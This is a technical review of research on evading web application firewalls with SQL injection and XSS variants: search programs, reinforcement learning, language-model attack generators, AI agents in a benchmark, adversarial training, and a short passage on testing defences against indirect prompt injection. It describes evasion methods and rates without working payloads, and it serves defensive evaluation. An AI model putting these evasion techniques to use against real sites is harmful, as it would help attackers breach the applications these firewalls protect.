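A search like WAF-A-MoLE's needs a score to guide it, which a firewall doesn't provide if it only passes or blocks each request. *A Machine Learning-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Testing Web Application Firewalls* (Appelt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacking program that builds its own score. The program generates random SQL injections from a grammar, sends them, and records which ones pass. It then breaks each attack into fragments and trains a decision tree to predict from the fragments whether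 an attack will pass. It ranks its attacks by this prediction, replaces single fragments in the best ones with alternatives from the grammar, sends the results, and retrains the tree. Each generation adds 4,000 attacks, and the program keeps the 500 most promising.

In this experiment, the attacker used machine learning and both targets were rule-based. The results therefore show how much an attacker can achieve by seeing only the WAF's decisions, but not how well a learned WAF would have resisted the same attack.

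One target was ModSecurity with the CRS, in a version now at least eight years old. In runs of 175 minutes, the guided searches found roughly ten times as many distinct attacks that got past the firewall as random generation. The other target was a financial institution's own WAF, where each run lasted 500 minutes. The researchers limited runs by time, but they also list response times of 180 to 855 milliseconds for some of the institution's services. At those speeds, a 500-minute run could send at most 35,000 to 167,000 requests, one after another.

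On the institution's WAF, the researchers tested 75 input fields and found attacks that passed for 29. All four of their methods, including random generation, succeeded on the same 29 fields. On the other 46, forty runs of 500 minutes each found no attacks that passed, probably because this WAF checks the type and length of each value before it looks for attack patterns. For example, a field that accepts only 16 to 19 digits rejects any value containing SQL.

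Guidance also helped much less there than on ModSecurity. In fields of up to 25 characters, the best guided search found about 30% more passing attacks than random generation. In the two fields limited to eight characters, random generation found about 40 passing attacks and guided search about 30. So few attacks passed in those fields that the decision tree learned little more than to predict "blocked" every time. An attacker who sees only the WAF's decisions needs some early successes to learn from, and a strict WAF allows few of them.

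### Attackers that learn to write variants

Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-designed search with a policy learned through trial and reward. *GenSQLi* (Babaey and Ravindran, 2024) describes work by Hemmati and colleagues, who used two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, to apply a set of changes to a malicious SQL injection step by step until it evades the WAF. In principle, the policy can apply what it learned from one attack to the next. But it must first be trained against some target, and a count of the queries it needs per attack after training excludes those used in training. *AdvSQLi* (2024), a study of commercial cloud firewalls, reports that reinforcement learning and score-ordered queues both fall short against such services. That fits the experiments above, since WAF-A-MoLE's queue depends on a score that those services don't normally return to visitors.

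A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains one model to produce samples and another to distinguish them from real ones. *GSQLi* uses a GAN to choose changes to existing SQL injection attacks, and claims that the modified attacks pass both learned detectors and ModSecurity while remaining usable. Without an evasion rate and a query budget, this claim shows only that some variants pass, which is true of nearly every WAF tested this way.

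Language models have become the most popular generators, and the published rates for them vary widely. Babaey and Ravindran gave GPT-4o a prompt with 11 handmade examples and asked for more attacks of the same kind. It produced 514, of which 475 worked on a MySQL database, and 422 of those (89%) passed ModSecurity with the latest CRS at the time. Google's Gemini Pro produced 393, of which 209 worked, and 118 of those (56.5%) passed. Amazon's AWS WAF let through 41% of the GPT-4o attacks.

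All 11 examples in the prompt had already passed the target WAF, so the 89% measures how often variations on working attacks also passed, not how often the model could get a blocked attack through. The 422 passing attacks probably exploit a small number of gaps, since 23 new rules stopped 99% of the generated attacks.

*Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (Karakoc and Yilmaz, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with 240,000 generated attacks and ten WAF configurations. Its RADAGAS generator gives a language model extracts from public collections of known attacks. In RefleXQLi, one model plans and writes an attack, and a second judges how suspicious it looks. For comparison, Karakoc and Yilmaz rebuilt GenSQLi from its published description and imitated sqlmap's attack database. The table shows, for some of the WAFs, the share of attacks that got through. The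 last column shows the share that ran successfully on a MySQL database.

| Generator | WAF-Brain | CNN-WAF | CRS, level 1 | CRS, level 2 | Ran in MySQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAGAS with DeepSeek-R1 | 92.49% | 78.39% | 0.28% | 0.00% | 60.96% |
| RADAGAS with GPT-4o | 74.56% | 61.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 64.20% |
| RefleXQLi | 85.77% | 70.01% | 5.70% | 0.00% | 27.80% |
| GenSQLi, rebuilt | 56.98% | 57.40% | 16.26% | 0.28% | 36.96% |
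| Imitation of sqlmap | 38.18% | 50.72% | 12.94% | 0.00% | 23.12% |

(The CRS columns are for ModSecurity.) The two learned detectors, WAF-Brain and CNN-WAF, did far worse than the hand-written rules. These results don't show that learned WAFs in general do worse than rules, because both detectors are research prototypes trained on public data, and Karakoc and Yilmaz point out that commercial models may detect more. Level 2 of the CRS also causes false alarms, which a test made only of attacks can't measure.

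In the last row, standard tool-style attacks, with no language model and no adaptation, passed WAF-Brain 38% of the time. WAF-Brain missed only about 3% in Demetrio and Costa's fixed test, which also drew its attacks from sqlmap and a similar tool. The two teams may have trained or configured WAF-Brain differently. Still, a good part of the 92% in the top row may come from the change of data rather than from language models, since the previous section showed that such a change can lower detection by itself.

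None of these generators used the WAF's decisions, either. RefleXQLi revises its attacks in up to three rounds, using criticism from its second model, and RADAGAS filters its own attacks using database checks and their similarity to earlier ones. Each generator wrote 1,000 attacks per run, and the researchers then tested them all. In effect, they used a language model to build a new fixed test set. An attacker who fed the WAF's decisions back to the same model would probably do better.

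The starting examples made a large difference. When Karakoc and Yilmaz gave their rebuilt GenSQLi the 11 original examples, its success rate against the CRS at level 1 rose from 16.26% to 39.80%, still less than half the 89% that Babaey and Ravindran reported. Most of the success came from the examples themselves. Averaged over all the targets, they scored 28.93% with no language model involved, compared with 29.84% for GenSQLi's variations on them and 35.78% for RefleXQLi's.

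Another problem with those averages, and with the paper's headline "bypass rates", is that they include the MySQL test as an eleventh target, so an attack that runs in the database is counted as if it had passed another WAF. RADAGAS with GPT-4o leads the main published comparison with 22.73%. Averaged over only the ten WAFs, its rate is 18.6%, behind RefleXQLi at 20.6% and marginally behind the rebuilt GenSQLi at 18.7%. The claim that RADAGAS is the best generator therefore depends on including the MySQL test in the average.

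### AI agents facing a firewall

Besides writing variants, an AI agent can explore the application, read error messages, run tools and change its plan. In October 2025, *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) tested seven language models as agents. Three of its challenges each placed a web application with a known vulnerability behind an up-to-date open-source WAF: ModSecurity with the CRS, Naxsi, or Coraza. Each model had five attempts per challenge and up to 150 steps per attempt. To prove success, it had to retrieve a hidden string from the compromised system.

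No model solved any of the three, but the models weren't very good at breaking into unprotected applications either. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 17 challenges with a single vulnerable host and no WAF, and DeepSeek-R1 solved none. When an agent fails behind a WAF, the WAF may have stopped a competent attack, or the agent may never have produced one. To tell which, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same application with the WAF switched off.

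The sample is also small. If the attempts were independent and equally hard, fifteen failures in a row for the best model are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 18% per attempt.

These scores also go out of date quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were smaller models in their families even at the time of the test. Liu and colleagues concluded that current models "do not yet pose a generalized cyber offense threat", which may have been fair for the seven models tested. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the 2025 score of zero should not reassure anyone running a WAF today. It is useful mainly as a baseline for repeating the test.

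### Why an average detection rate gives no guarantee

Suppose that a WAF detects 99% of the variants of an attack, so that each variant passes with probability $p = 0.01$. If the variants were independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ tries passes would be

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a WAF detects 99% of variants and each try is independent, an attacker has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one variant through in 500 tries, and 299 tries are enough for a 95% chance. If the WAF detects 99.99%, the chance in 500 tries falls to 4.9%, but about 30,000 tries would raise it to 95%. Appelt and colleagues' 500-minute runs could have included that many requests.

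Variants are not independent, and the true figure can be far lower or somewhat higher than the formula suggests. For random tries with the same average chance of success, unequal chances can only lower the figure. If a rule reacts to something that no allowed change can remove, for example, every variant fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the 1% is an average over fields like those of the financial institution, where 29 of 75 let anything through. The chance would be about 2.6% per try in those 29 fields and zero in the other 46. After 500 random tries, an attacker would almost certainly succeed in the 29 and never in the rest, so the overall probability of success would be 39% instead of 99.3%.

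Duplicate attacks also lower the attacker's chance of success. In Karakoc and Yilmaz's experiment, only 23% of the attacks that RADAGAS generated with GPT-4o were distinct. A WAF with fixed rules handles identical requests identically, so 500 tries amount to only about 116 different ones, and the chance that at least one gets through falls from 99.3% to 69%. An operator can reduce it further by blocking a visitor after a run of rejected requests.

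But a guided program, which learns from each of the firewall's responses, becomes more likely to succeed as it goes. Against SQLiGoT, one guided WAF-A-MoLE run succeeded where 100 random ones had failed. A single success also makes later ones easier, because similar variants often pass too and the attacker can try disguising another attack in the same way.

Which effect is stronger depends on the WAF and the field, and can't be determined from the detection rate. A WAF with 99% detection might withstand every attack on the one field that matters, or it might fail within a few requests. The only way to find out is to run a search with a stated budget on many separate attacks and count how many get through.

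### Whether the altered attacks still worked, and what the rates count

It is easy to get an attack past a filter by making it harmless, so an experiment has to show that the variants that pass still do damage. The studies differ a good deal in how well they show this.

| Study | WAF's answer during the search | Check that the attack still works | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demetrio and Costa | Score | None beyond the design of the changes | Rounds until one attack passes |
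| Appelt and colleagues | Blocked or passed | Observed in the databases of two applications; none for the financial institution | Distinct passing attacks |
| Babaey and Ravindran | None while generating | Run in MySQL before the WAF test | Share of working variants that pass |
| Karakoc and Yilmaz | None while generating | Run in MySQL, reported separately | Share of all variants that pass, repeats included |
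| Liu and colleagues | Whatever the agent can observe | Agent must retrieve a hidden string | Challenges solved in five attempts |

Demetrio and Costa rely on the argument that their changes cannot alter what a query does. The argument is good for spacing and letter case, but according to a footnote in the companion paper, the two forms in one of their operator replacements are equivalent only for certain kinds of value. One such error in a long chain of changes is enough to break the attack, and WAF-A-MoLE's hardest targets took well over a hundred rounds.

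Appelt and colleagues monitored the SQL that reached the databases behind ModSecurity and confirmed that attacks that passed the firewall could exploit two of the three applications. Behind the financial institution's WAF, they replaced the real services with a stand-in that replayed recorded responses, so "passed" there means only that the WAF forwarded the request.

A database check confirms only that an attack works on that database. Babaey and Ravindran took the 475 attacks that had worked on MySQL and ran them on PostgreSQL, another common database, where 270 failed. An attacker who doesn't know which database a site uses will therefore waste part of the query budget on variants that can't work there.

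Karakoc and Yilmaz measured separately how many attacks passed the firewall and how many ran in the database, but an attack must do both to work. For RefleXQLi against WAF-Brain, 85.77% of the attacks passed and 27.80% ran in MySQL. If both figures refer to the same set of attacks, between 13.6% and 27.8% did both, which is less than a third of the pass rate.

The researchers checked one set of successful attacks by hand, the 813 that the rebuilt GenSQLi got past the CRS at level 1. They classed 11.2% as malformed and another 29.3% as always-true conditions, which they consider no real threat. Dismissing the always-true conditions is debatable, since they are a classic way to get past a login form. Removing only the malformed attacks would lower the bypass rate from 16.26% to about 14.4%, and removing both groups would lower it to 9.7%.

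The share of variants that pass a firewall can differ widely from the share of attacks that do. Suppose a test generates 100 variants of each of ten blocked attacks, and 100 of the 1,000 variants pass. The evasion rate per variant is 10%. The rate per attack is 100% if ten variants of every attack pass, because the attacker can get all ten attacks through, but only 10% if all 100 come from a single attack. A generator can also raise its rate per variant by producing more variants like one that has already passed. In Karakoc and Yilmaz's tests, RADAGAS tended to score higher at settings that allowed its attacks to be more alike, with a modest correlation of 0.37 over 48 configurations.

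The same rules may block attacks at different rates depending on which WAF runs them. Karakoc and Yilmaz ran version 4.8.0 of the CRS in both ModSecurity and Coraza, a newer open-source WAF. With the 11 original examples, the rebuilt GenSQLi passed ModSecurity 39.80% of the time at level 1 and Coraza only 1.22%. The gap must come from how the two programs process requests or how the researchers set them up, but they don't explain it. Until someone does, bypass rates "against the CRS" are hard to compare between studies.

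Finally, a failed attempt had little consequence for the attacking programs beyond the time it took. WAF-A-MoLE ran on the same machine as its targets, and some detectors' scores collapsed within the first milliseconds of computation. On a live site, thousands of rejected requests from one source would stand out in the logs, and an operator could block that source. This defence works best when attackers have to practise on the site itself, but they can practise against the plain CRS on their own machines. Developers can prepare too, as Floris and colleagues did by training their models on attacks altered to evade them.

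## Experiments in hardening the models

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks altered to evade it, still labeled as attacks. Floris and colleagues published ModSec-AdvLearn, their version for WAFs, in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in June 2025. They believe it is the first demonstration that the method works in this field. The training sharply reduced the success of one attack program, but they did not test whether a different program would do better against the hardened model.

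### How ModSec-AdvLearn works

The model builds on ModSec-Learn and its learned rule weights. Floris and colleagues count 62 SQL injection rules, two more than in the earlier paper, so the model receives each request as a list $x$ of 62 ones and zeros.

To evade the model, an attacker has to change that list. As a simplification, suppose that the attacker can switch any $\lambda$ entries on or off at will. The best weights for that situation solve

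$$\min_{w} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_1 \le \lambda} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f_w(x_i + \delta_i)\big).$$

Here $f_w$ is the model's score with weights $w$, $y_i$ is the correct label of request $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the attacker's change to that request's list. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows with the error in the score. The inner maximum gives the most damaging change for the current weights, and the outer minimum is a search for weights that keep this worst damage as small as possible.

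Solving this directly takes too much computation, but linear models allow a shortcut. Changing $\lambda$ entries can lower a linear score by at most $\lambda$ times the largest weight, so a penalty on the largest weight can replace the inner search:

$$\min_{w} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f_w(x_i)\big) + \lambda \|w\|_\infty,$$

where $\|w\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest weight. (With yes/no entries this overstates the attacker's power somewhat. Nobody can switch off the heaviest rule twice, so the $\lambda$ changes have to fall on different rules.)

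To see why the penalty helps, suppose an attack fires six rules whose weights add up to 6, and the WAF blocks at 3. If one rule has a weight of 5 and the other five have 0.2 each, an attacker who silences the heavy rule brings the score down to 1 and gets through. If all six weights are 1, the attacker has to silence four rules. In general, when an attack scores $m$ above the threshold and no weight is larger than $t$, the attacker has to change the outcome of at least $m/t$ rules.

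Floris and colleagues apply this idea to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin. They keep every weight between $-t$ and $t$ and call the result SecSVM.

The weakness of this approach is that attackers can't edit the list. They can edit only the text of the attack, and the rules then produce whatever list they produce. One rewrite may silence five rules together and set off a sixth, while other combinations may be impossible for any working attack. Robustness to changes in the list is feature-level robustness, and robustness to changes in the attack itself is attack-level robustness. For the latter, the problem becomes

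$$\min_{w} \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f_w(\phi(h(z_i, \delta_i)))\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the text of the request, $h$ rewrites it using changes from the permitted set $\Delta$, and $\phi$ runs the CRS rules on the result. The new $\delta_i$ describes a rewrite, not a list of switched rules.

No formula gives the inner maximum here, so the researchers approximate it with WAF-A-MoLE, the score-guided search program from the previous section. They train an ordinary model, run the program against it on 5,000 of the training attacks, put the altered versions in the training data and train again. The 5,000 attacks are half of those in the WAF-A-MoLE training data and a quarter of those in the ModSec-Learn data. The min-max formula describes an attacker who adapts to every change in the model's weights, but the researchers alter the attacks only once, before retraining.

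### Detection under attack

Floris and colleagues set aside 2,000 attacks from each data set and used WAF-A-MoLE to alter them, with at most 2,000 queries per attack. They ran a new search against every model, so the hardened models were tested on attacks made for them. This is a much stronger test than replaying attacks that had evaded the old models.

The table shows detection at a 1% false alarm rate. The learned models use all 62 rules, and the CRS rows show the default level that did best on unaltered attacks. The plain SVM has $\ell_1$ regularization, a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

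| Data set | Model | Unaltered attacks | Altered attacks | Altered attacks, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAF-A-MoLE | CRS, level 2 | 66.82% | 45.86% | – |
| WAF-A-MoLE | Random forest | 87.00% | 64.30% | 84.90% |
| WAF-A-MoLE | SVM | 86.80% | 63.97% | 82.55% |
| WAF-A-MoLE | SecSVM | 82.58% | 58.68% | 81.84% |
| ModSec-Learn | CRS, level 1 | 92.80% | 59.50% | – |
| ModSec-Learn | Random forest | 99.56% | 87.45% | 95.07% |
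| ModSec-Learn | SVM | 99.41% | 69.86% | 93.46% |
| ModSec-Learn | SecSVM | 99.50% | 98.26% | 98.41% |

Without adversarial training, the random forest missed about 26% of the attacks it had initially blocked on the WAF-A-MoLE set once the program had altered them. With adversarial training, it missed under 3%. For the plain SVM on the other set, the evasion rate fell from about 30% to about 6%. Hardening had little effect on the detection of unaltered attacks. The SVM's detection rate fell by 1.5 points on the WAF-A-MoLE set, and the random forest's rose slightly on both sets.

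These are large improvements, though smaller than the abstract makes them sound. It claims up to 85% more robustness and up to 30% more detection, and both figures are relative. The hardened random forest's 84.90% is 85% more than the CRS's 45.86%, which makes a gain of 39 percentage points. The random forest's 87.00% on unaltered attacks is 30% more than 66.82%, or 20 points. (By coincidence, a reader who mistakes the 85% for the detection rate under attack is nearly right.)

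Adversarial training accounts for only about half of the 39 points. The random forest with ordinary training already caught 64.30% of the altered attacks, 18 points more than the CRS, because it combined the rules better. The 85% came from a random forest, which is not a linear model, although the paper's conclusion attributes the result to linear models. The best hardened linear model reached 82.55%, a relative gain of 80%. An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial ModSecurity*, reported improvements of 21% in detection and 42% in robustness, so the headline figures evidently depend a good deal on the set-up.

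The paper's discussion of the default rules contains two mistakes. The text says that levels 3 and 4 detect around 58% of altered attacks on the ModSec-Learn set, but the table lists 31.07% and 30.85%. The text also calls detection below 50% "worse than random guessing", but a detector that flags requests at random flags the same share of attacks as of legitimate requests, so at a 1% false alarm rate it would catch 1% of the attacks. The default rules are therefore far better than chance, although they do badly against altered attacks.

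### Limiting the weights without retraining

Before adversarial training, SecSVM had not been trained on altered attacks, and its only protection was the limit on its weights. It still detected 98.26% of altered attacks on the ModSec-Learn set, more than the random forest did even after adversarial training.

On the WAF-A-MoLE set, SecSVM detected only 58.68% of the altered attacks, less than the plain SVM. It detected 76.71% with only the rules up to level 2, so the additional rules made it less robust. Floris and colleagues suggest that, at the higher levels, the model relied on patterns that the attacks removed.

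This failure is mathematically possible because the limit on the weights determines how many rules an attacker has to change, but not how many rewrites that takes. If one rewrite stops several rules from firing, spreading the model's weight across those rules adds little protection. The researchers also chose the limit by the F1 score on ordinary training data, so the tuning did not favour robustness.

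### What adversarial training changed in the model

To explain the improvement, Floris and colleagues compared how often each rule fired on the original attacks and on the altered ones. WAF-A-MoLE's alterations evaded more than a third of the rules, had no effect on some others, and inadvertently triggered a few that had not fired on the original attacks. Most of the ordinary SVM's positive weight was on the rules that WAF-A-MoLE could evade, and adversarial training moved weight to the rest.

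Moving weight to rules that WAF-A-MoLE can't avoid triggering is an improvement if other attackers can't avoid them either. The benefit of moving weight to the side-effect rules is more doubtful, because those rules match traces of how WAF-A-MoLE rewrites attacks, and an attacker who rewrites them differently may not leave those traces. This is the same shortcut problem as in the fixed test sets, except that the model may now be detecting the tool that altered the attack instead of the tool that wrote it.

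The test could not show this, because the same program altered both the training and the test attacks, using the same seven kinds of change. Running the program afresh against each model shows that the model withstands this program's search, but an attacker can use another program. *ShellForge* (2026) raises the same objection to work on webshells, scripts that intruders leave on a server to control it. Training a detector against hand-made changes can help with those changes, but the pressure on the detector is "bounded by the operator set", meaning the list of changes that the attack program can make.

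It is difficult to say how hard the test was. The simulated attacker saw the model's scores and had a generous 2,000 queries per attack, but it could use only WAF-A-MoLE's changes and had no strategy designed for the hardened model. The experiment covered only SQL injection. Floris and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks optimized against ModSec-AdvLearn still succeed, and they trace some of the successes to negative weights that the hardened SVM gives to rules WAF-A-MoLE can manipulate.

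### Hardening against changes no attacker can make

In *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection*, Musoke, Badii and Ashlam (2026) tested both kinds of robustness on the same detector, which makes the gap between them unusually easy to see. A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers. Three classifiers use this list to estimate the probability that the query is an attack and the probability that it is benign. A final neural network uses the resulting six probabilities to decide whether the query is an attack.

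The researchers hardened only this last step. They used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the model's error:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.10$, each of the six probabilities shifts by 0.10. Accuracy was 99.77% under this attack and 99.81% without it, a difference of two or three mistakes in 6,184 queries. This small drop is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. If the three classifiers are as accurate as reported, most of their probabilities are probably close to 0 or 1, and a shift from 0.99 to 0.89 seldom changes the classification. The attack is also unrealistic, because no attacker can shift those probabilities directly.

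Musoke and colleagues then rewrote the 2,291 attacks in the test set and ran them through the whole detector. Changes of letter case and spacing made no difference, because the language model ignores both. One other class of layout change lowered the detection rate from 99.74% to 96.38%, raising the number of missed attacks from 6 to about 83. The plain SVM, one of the ensemble's three classifiers, detected 97.21% of the same rewrites without adversarial training. The researchers acknowledge that the hardened detector therefore had no advantage over its own unhardened component.

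Musoke and colleagues applied a fixed list of changes, with no search for the best rewrite. The abstract gives only the 99.77%, and a reader looking for a "robust" detector would have to reach the end of the results to find the other figure. (The abstract also credits the ensemble with a 140-fold speed advantage over the SVM. Since the ensemble needs the SVM's output before it can decide, that timing presumably covers only the final network.)

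### Repairing the rules

Other groups have written new rules to block the attacks that got through, without changing the model. *WAFBOOSTER* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automated both finding such attacks and writing the rules for eight WAFs. The researchers first train a neural network to imitate a WAF's decisions. A second network generates attacks that get past the imitation, and the researchers send these to the real WAF. From the attacks that pass, the program extracts the fragments that most influence the WAF's decision, groups similar ones and turns each group into a new pattern to block.

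On average across the eight WAFs and three types of attack, the share of generated attacks rejected rose from 21% to 96%. For SQL injection against ModSecurity it rose from 16% to 96%, and the new rules blocked none of the legitimate test requests. But Wu and colleagues measured the 96% on attacks that their generator had produced before the repair, and they don't report running it again on the repaired WAFs. The result is useful evidence that the new rules cover the holes already found, but it doesn't measure detection of attacks from someone who searches for new holes.

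*GenXSS* (2025) describes a similar cycle for cross-site scripting, in which a language model generated 264 attacks. Of these, 83% passed a validity check on a deliberately vulnerable application. A combination of machine learning and language models then turned the attacks that got past the WAF into new rules.

The value of a repair depends on whether the attacks used to develop it would work. Wu and colleagues describe several checks that their attacks are harmful, including tests in a controlled environment, yet their correction step treats a command with a slightly misspelt SQL keyword as valid, even though a database would reject it. If the test contains many such commands, both the 16% and the 96% partly reflect harmless text.

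Pasini, Maragliano and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Scripting Adversarial Attacks Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a related flaw when they replicated a well-known attack on neural XSS detectors. The original researchers reported that more than 90% of their altered scripts escaped detection, but they had not checked whether the scripts still worked. The detectors also kept only the most frequent 10% of the words and symbols in their training data and replaced everything else with a placeholder, so an altered script could escape detection just because the change turned a telling part of it into a placeholder.

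Pasini and colleagues still achieved an escape rate above 96% with an automatic validity check built into the attacker's training, so the detectors really were weak. The check also matters for hardening a model, because training on broken scripts teaches the model to block harmless text, and counting broken scripts in the test makes the measured robustness meaningless, whether it is high or low.

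### Attacking a defence anew

Image-classifier researchers ran into the problem of outdated tests well before WAF researchers did. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that existing attack programs were developed and tuned against existing defences, so they may fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to its strength. It describes tests using attacks that aren't adapted to the defence as necessary but "of very limited utility".

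*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines the alternative, an adaptive attack, as one made after the defence is complete by someone who knows how it works. If the defenders then change anything, they need a new attack that takes the change into account. By this standard, the test that produced WAFBooster's 96% ended too early. Floris and colleagues went further by running their search program against each finished model, but they had used the same program in training.

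The 2018 paper also recommends that, when several attack programs are available, an attack count as stopped only if the WAF blocks every version that any of the programs can find. Suppose that two programs each get 20 of 100 attacks past a WAF. Detection is 80% against either program alone. If the two sets of 20 don't overlap, an attacker with both programs gets 40 attacks through, and detection is 60%.

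Researchers who try to follow this advice often fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each must be tuned to the defence. To attack ModSec-AdvLearn this way, a person would need to study the new weights and look for rewrites that don't trigger the side-effect rules. WAF-A-MoLE can't do this analysis, although its search may find some of the same rewrites by chance.

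The same argument has since been made about language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examine defences against prompts that trick a model into harmful behaviour. Developers typically test these defences on a fixed list of attacks or with weak search methods not designed to beat them, a process the paper calls flawed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's own models, makes the same criticism of academic work and describes tests in which the attack accounts for the defence.

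Two papers from September 2026 show more demanding ways to test a hardened model. Both concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. *CoER* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other, then froze the defender and kept training the attacker. *CoDeL* (2026) tested a hardened defender on two adaptive attack suites without retraining it. On one suite, 8.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 18.9% against the best competing defence. The attacks were new to the defender, but both suites build on the test environment in which it was trained.

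WAF research has little comparable to this. Karakoc and Yilmaz's 2026 comparison included no adversarially trained model among its ten WAF configurations, although its attack generators were unrelated to WAF-A-MoLE and so would have suited such a test.

Results could depend heavily on the choice of attack program. Wu and colleagues got 24% of SQL injections past ModSecurity by applying WAF-A-MoLE's changes at random, without its guided search, and 84% with their own generator. Some of that gap may come from commands that no longer work, and ModSecurity is not a hardened model. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that a model which withstands WAF-A-MoLE will withstand another program. Floris and colleagues have released their code, so another group could run an independent generator against ModSec-AdvLearn, check in a database that the altered attacks still work, and measure how much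 of the 84.90% remains.

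## Researchers' tests of commercial firewalls from the outside

Floris and colleagues could retrain their model and read its weights. Companies that buy a WAF and independent researchers usually can do neither, but a researcher can rent the product, put it in front of a deliberately vulnerable website and attack that website.

The product then either blocks each request, usually with an error code, or lets it through to the website, where the researcher can record it. The researcher cannot see the model, its score, its training data, the version running that day or which layer of the product made the decision. The results show how often the product let attacks through in one configuration, but they show much less about the model inside. Some of the products in these tests may not have been running a model.

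### Altered attacks against seven services

Qu, Ling and Wu tested seven products with an automatic attack program and presented the results in *AutoSpear*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2022. Four were rule sets from Amazon Web Services (AWS), F5, Fortinet and Cyber Security Cloud, which customers rent for use on Amazon's WAF. The others were Cloudflare's Pro plan, Wallarm, and the open-source ModSecurity with version 3.3.2 of the CRS at level 1.

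*AdvSQLi*, the 2024 study of cloud firewalls mentioned earlier, describes the same program under a new name. Of its 56 evasion rates for the seven products, 55 agree with those in the talk, so the two publications count as one experiment. The 2024 paper therefore describes the products as they were in 2022 or earlier.

The researchers objected to WAF-A-MoLE's reliance on scores and also to the way it edits attacks. It treats them as plain text, so a replacement meant for a short SQL operator can change the same letters inside a longer word and break the attack.

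Their own program splits the SQL in an attack into a tree of parts and uses a grammar to list equivalents for each part. It then treats the choice of replacements like moves in a game, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from the Go program AlphaGo. At each point it explores the choice $v'$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q(v')}{N(v')} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(v)}{N(v')}},$$

where $N(v')$ is the number of times it has tried that choice, $Q(v')$ is the total reward from those tries, $N(v)$ is the number of visits to the preceding step, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours choices that have done well, and the second favours choices that the program has hardly tried. The reward can be a plain "passed" or "blocked", so the search needs no score.

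To check that altered attacks still worked, the researchers used each tool to make about 10,000 variants of 100 handmade attacks and ran them on six vulnerable web services. All the variants from the new program worked, but half of WAF-A-MoLE's were broken after four rounds of changes. Floris and colleagues used WAF-A-MoLE both to harden their models and to test them, so some of the altered attacks in their experiment may also have been harmless.

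The researchers sent 1,000 SQL injections from each of two public collections to a site behind each product. The program could then make up to 100 queries for each blocked attack. The table shows the results for one of the collections, HttpParamsDataset, which combines attacks from CSIC 2010 with output from sqlmap. The first three columns of figures are for attacks sent as ordinary parameters in the web address, and the last is for the same attacks wrapped in JSON, a common format for structured data. The two "got through" columns include both attacks that passed unaltered and those that passed after alteration.

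| Product | Unaltered attacks missed | Evasion rate | Got through in total | Got through in total, as JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS rules | 5.3% | 18.69% | 23.0% | 95.8% |
| F5 rules on AWS | 40.7% | 82.46% | 89.6% | 90.4% |
| Cyber Security Cloud rules on AWS | 19.7% | 77.33% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Fortinet rules on AWS | 8.8% | 53.40% | 57.5% | 84.8% |
| Cloudflare Pro | 8.1% | 21.33% | 27.7% | 48.8% |
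| Wallarm | 1.4% | 18.76% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| ModSecurity with the CRS | 0.1% | 11.61% | 11.7% | 59.3% |

ModSecurity let through the fewest attacks in ordinary form. It did much worse with JSON because its engine does not parse JSON in the part of the request that held the attacks. A researcher from the project said this was by design. AWS's own rules missed 60.2% of the attacks in JSON before the program altered them.

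Dark Reading's *Transforming SQL Queries Bypasses WAF Security* (2022) incorrectly presented the share of unaltered attacks that each product missed, between 3% and 63%, as the program's success rate.

The program needed few tries. Against ModSecurity, its successful searches took about ten queries on average, counting only attacks that a random search with WAF-A-MoLE's changes also got through. Guidance did not always matter much, either. Against Cloudflare, choosing at random among the new program's changes achieved an evasion rate of 20.13%, close to the guided search's 21.33%. (The random search may have had more queries to work with.)

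The researchers confirmed that variants of their 100 handmade attacks still worked. They did not check variants from the public collections behind the table, which would have meant setting up many different databases. They also reported no false alarm rates for the commercial products. Qu and colleagues warned in the talk that results from their settings and samples cannot fully represent how the products perform in general.

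### The open detectors in the same experiment

The program also attacked WAF-Brain and two neural networks that the researchers had trained on the public collections, this time with access to the detectors' scores. One of the networks, an LSTM, detected all 1,000 unaltered attacks from the second collection at a 1% false alarm rate, but the program got 78.80% of them through after altering them. On HttpParamsDataset, the same kind of network missed one unaltered attack in 1,000, and the evasion rate was 23.62%. The evasion rate against WAF-Brain at the same false alarm rate was 100% on both collections.

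The home-made network, at 23.62%, may not be more robust than F5's rules, at 82.46%, because the tests differed in three ways, each of which could change the ranking. The researchers had trained the network on requests from the same collection as the test, but nobody had prepared F5's rules for that collection. The network ran at a known false alarm rate, while F5's is unknown. The attacker also had more information about the network than about F5's rules.

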